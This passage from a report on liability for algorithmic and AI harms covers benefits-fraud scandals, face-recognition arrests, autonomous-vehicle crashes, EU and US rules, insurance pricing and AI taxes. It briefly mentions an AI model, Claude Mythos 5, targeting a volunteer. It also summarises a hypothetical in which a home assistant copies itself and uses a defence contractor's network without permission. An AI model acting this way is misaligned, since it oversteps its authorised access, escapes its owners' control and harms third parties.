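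| **Netherlands** | At least €30,000 for each recognised parent | About 6 |

Taxpayers, including the victims, funded all of these payments. The officials who chose the systems didn't pay, and many had presumably moved on by the time the money was due. If a company loses $20 million, its shareholders may demand changes, but an agency can often get the money from the general budget, so its managers may hardly notice the cost.

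Fines on public bodies have the same weakness. The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful use of nationality data and €3.7 million over a fraud blacklist, but the fines mainly moved public money from one part of the government to another.

Individual police officers rarely pay either. Schwartz (2014), in *Police Indemnification*, found that officers in a large sample of American jurisdictions personally paid 0.02% of the money plaintiffs received in civil rights cases. Their employers covered nearly all the rest. Suppliers often aren't sued. The ACLU complaint for Robert Dillon names a city, two officers and a sheriff as defendants, but not the company that made the face recognition software.

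A victim who wins nothing bears the cost alone. The man known as "Nick", whom Jacksonville police wrongly arrested, lost $45,000, according to Payne.

### Official immunity and the Kentucky ruling

American officials have qualified immunity, a defence that companies lack. An official doesn't have to pay damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established in law. The first victims of a new technology's errors may be unable to show this, because no earlier case resembles theirs.

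In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit. As ID Tech reported, Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. The detective who identified Osorio had a warrant, which often protects an officer. But the judge saw good reason to believe that no one would have issued it if the detective had fully explained how he made the identification.

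The ruling could help other people arrested after a face search, but its reach is limited. At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, and the detective can raise immunity again after the evidence is gathered. Other courts don't have to follow a single trial judge's decision. The ruling also applies only to an uncorroborated match. In Dillon's case, police could argue that they had corroboration because a witness picked him from a photo lineup, even though the search had probably biased the lineup.

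Legislation could settle the question faster. A New Jersey committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

### New rules in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Victims don't need to have bought the product, so an injured pedestrian can claim.

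Several of its provisions address problems from the crash cases. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is likely correct. These provisions could matter a great deal in a case like Benavides's, where, according to Electrek, the judge sanctioned Tesla for failing to hand over crash data.

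The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by its software updates or by its failure to supply a safety update. Florida law, by contrast, judges a design by the state of the art when the company made the product. Tesla's supporters rely on that rule because cars in 2019 generally lacked the features the plaintiffs wanted.

The directive does much less for people wrongly accused. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. Discrimination, loss of privacy and purely financial losses don't count by themselves, so a Dutch parent who had to repay €9,000 because of a risk score would generally have no claim under it. The directive also mainly targets manufacturers and suppliers, not agencies that use a product.

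The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier for victims to prove that a company's or agency's fault had led to a harmful output, including one that violated fundamental rights. They would still have had to prove the fault itself. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, which leaves such claims to each country's own law.

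### Reporting duties and proposals in the United States

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty for breaking this rule. Reporting helps victims and regulators find out that software was involved, so a larger share of victims can sue, though it doesn't itself make a company pay for an injury. American police have no comparable national duty to report arrests that follow a mistaken face match.

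No federal law currently makes AI developers generally liable to third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Under such a rule, the volunteer whom Claude Mythos 5 targeted could have sued Anthropic if the attack had done damage. The draft covers frontier AI, so it probably wouldn't help someone with a wrong COMPAS score. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

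State legislatures are also under pressure to limit liability. Electrek describes a Florida bill that would have restricted claims against the makers of advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

### Harm that nobody can trace

The earlier example assumed that one victim in five could win. For some harms the proportion may be close to zero. A suspect may never learn that police ran a face search. A detained defendant can't show that they would have stayed out of trouble if released. A resident of Leonia might trace the traffic to Waze but would struggle to prove how much any one car had harmed them.

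Software agents make it even harder to trace harm to the company responsible. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that creates 17 copies of itself to improve an internet connection. The copies consult other companies' agents, and together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. Three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and no company accepts responsibility for the agent that approved the plan.

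Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of legal entity, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property and be sued, and every action on its behalf would carry a digital certificate that traced back to the owners. They expect the law would have to require this, because too few owners would volunteer.

The A-corp proposal would help a victim find someone to sue. But an owner could give an A-corp too little money to pay damages, which would leave it judgment-proof. The proposal would need an insurance requirement, or a rule that owners pay when the A-corp can't. Arbel and colleagues do say that owners could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

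### Slow courts

The final ruling on a 2019 crash will come at least seven years later. If a company discounts future costs by 8% a year, it values a payment due in seven years at only 58% of the amount, unless the court adds interest. In the $10 million example, that delay would raise the share of victims who must win from 25% to about 43%. The car's software will also have changed many times by then, so engineers can learn little about the current version from a verdict on the old one.

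Regulators can act faster. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, long before any court could have decided a claim.

### The risk of delaying safer systems

Business groups warn that liability can lead to deaths. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber wrote with three other industry groups, including a trade association for insurers, asks the appeals court to overturn the Tesla verdict. It argues that the jury punished Tesla for offering one safety technology without adding others, and that manufacturers will respond by leaving such technology out.

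The brief discusses three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had: a map-based limit on where Autopilot works, a camera that watches the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. According to the brief, the third would have made the car brake for dangers that don't exist, which could cause a collision with the car behind. This trade-off is real, and it also worried Uber. But it doesn't apply to the other two features, either of which might have prevented the crash.

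The brief also relies on a legal test of whether a product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and argues that consumers in 2019 would not have expected these features. But Benavides was standing beside a parked car and had no part in the purchase, so a test based on buyers' expectations could leave out her interests, much as a loss function can. Florida courts also use a second test, which compares the foreseeable risks of a design with those of a reasonable alternative and can include risks to bystanders.

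Having to pay ordinary compensation shouldn't do much to deter companies from deploying a system that really is safer than people. By Waymo's figures, its cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93. If its crashes were as harmful on average as human drivers' crashes, Waymo could pay 13 times as much per crash and still pay less in total.

Waymo would pay for the 7 but receive nothing for the 86 that didn't happen. Many human drivers carry too little insurance to cover a severe injury. Making a company pay in full while drivers pay in part could therefore delay a safer service, and large punitive awards make this more likely. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that higher liability costs were associated with more research spending in most of the American industries they studied, but with less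 where those costs were very high. The business groups' concern therefore has some support as an argument about the size of awards, but not as one against liability itself.

### Insurance prices

Insurance could turn the cost of rare, delayed lawsuits into a regular expense. If an insurer charged a fleet operator more for riskier software, the operator would have a reason to fix a fault before anyone sued, but the insurer would first need to know how risky the software is.

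Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, explains why this liability is difficult to price. Waymo had only two third-party injury claims in 25.3 million miles. Insurers normally make up for a shortage of claims by collecting more years of data, but each software release can change the risk, so older data may not reflect the risk of the current software.

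Insurers handle sparse data by mixing a customer's own record with a wider average. With a credibility weight $Z$ between 0 and 1, the simplest version of the method sets

$$\text{expected claim rate} = Z \times \text{own rate} + (1-Z) \times \text{average rate}$$

Jang used 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles to estimate weights for four cities, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.46. If a city has a weight of 0.3 and a crash rate half the average, the formula lowers its expected rate by only 15%. The weights for a single software version would be even lower, because each version has driven fewer miles. A company that fixes a fault might therefore wait a long time for a lower premium.

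Jang proposes drawing more on data from cities with similar streets and traffic, but showing that this predicts better would take about twelve cities. Until insurers can price the software's risk more precisely, they could offer discounts for specific features, such as a rule against moving after a collision until the software has accounted for every pedestrian nearby.

### Taxes

A tax can put a price on harm without a victim having to sue. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three purposes for taxing AI: to discourage harmful activity, to redistribute its costs and gains, and to pay for oversight. The US Congress can often pass tax measures with a simple majority in the Senate, which makes them easier to enact than many other rules.

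Current proposals mostly concern other harms. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly's plan would collect contributions from technology firms to support workers, infrastructure and environmental repair. Virginia has approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use. None of these measures would make a welfare agency or a car company count the harm its errors cause.

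The effect of a tax depends on what is taxed. A tax on every robotaxi mile would reduce driving but give the company no reason to make each mile safer. A tax on every injury would work much like strict liability, except that it wouldn't depend on the victim's ability to sue. It would need reliable injury reports, but it would also give companies a new reason to leave injuries out of them.

Faivre and Cen doubt that taxes are a good way to address violations of rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Such violations are hard to measure, and a tax can also imply that a company may commit them as long as it pays. Wrongful arrest seems to belong in the same category.

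### Evidence that payment changed a design

Detroit's settlement with Williams is the clearest example of one that changed how a deployer used its software. Besides paying him $300,000, the city agreed that police would no longer arrest someone solely on a face recognition result, or on a photo lineup that followed directly from one. It also agreed to train officers and to review past cases in which police had used the technology to get an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years. The agreement changed police procedure but not the software. Because the changes were terms of the settlement, they also don't show that having to pay Williams persuaded the city to make them.

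In the other cases, the changes came before the largest payments. In 2015, Michigan stopped making fraud findings by computer alone, seven years before its $20 million settlement. Australia stopped relying on averaged income in November 2019, when it was about to concede a test case over a single debt. Lawsuits probably helped in both countries, but more through publicity and the prospect of losing in court than through compensation.

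The timing is similar for cars. Cruise recalled its software before it paid any of its penalties. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers, after an NHTSA investigation and well before the Miami verdict. Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on after the Tempe crash, but it was also under federal investigation and needed permission to test again, so nobody can tell how much its settlement influenced that decision.

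Companies may also make changes because they *expect* to pay, and a list of settlements would not show those changes. A researcher would need internal records to find them, such as a memo about raising the penalty for near-collisions because of estimated legal liability. No company discussed here has published such a record. There is no public case in which a payment to a third party demonstrably led a company to change a loss function.
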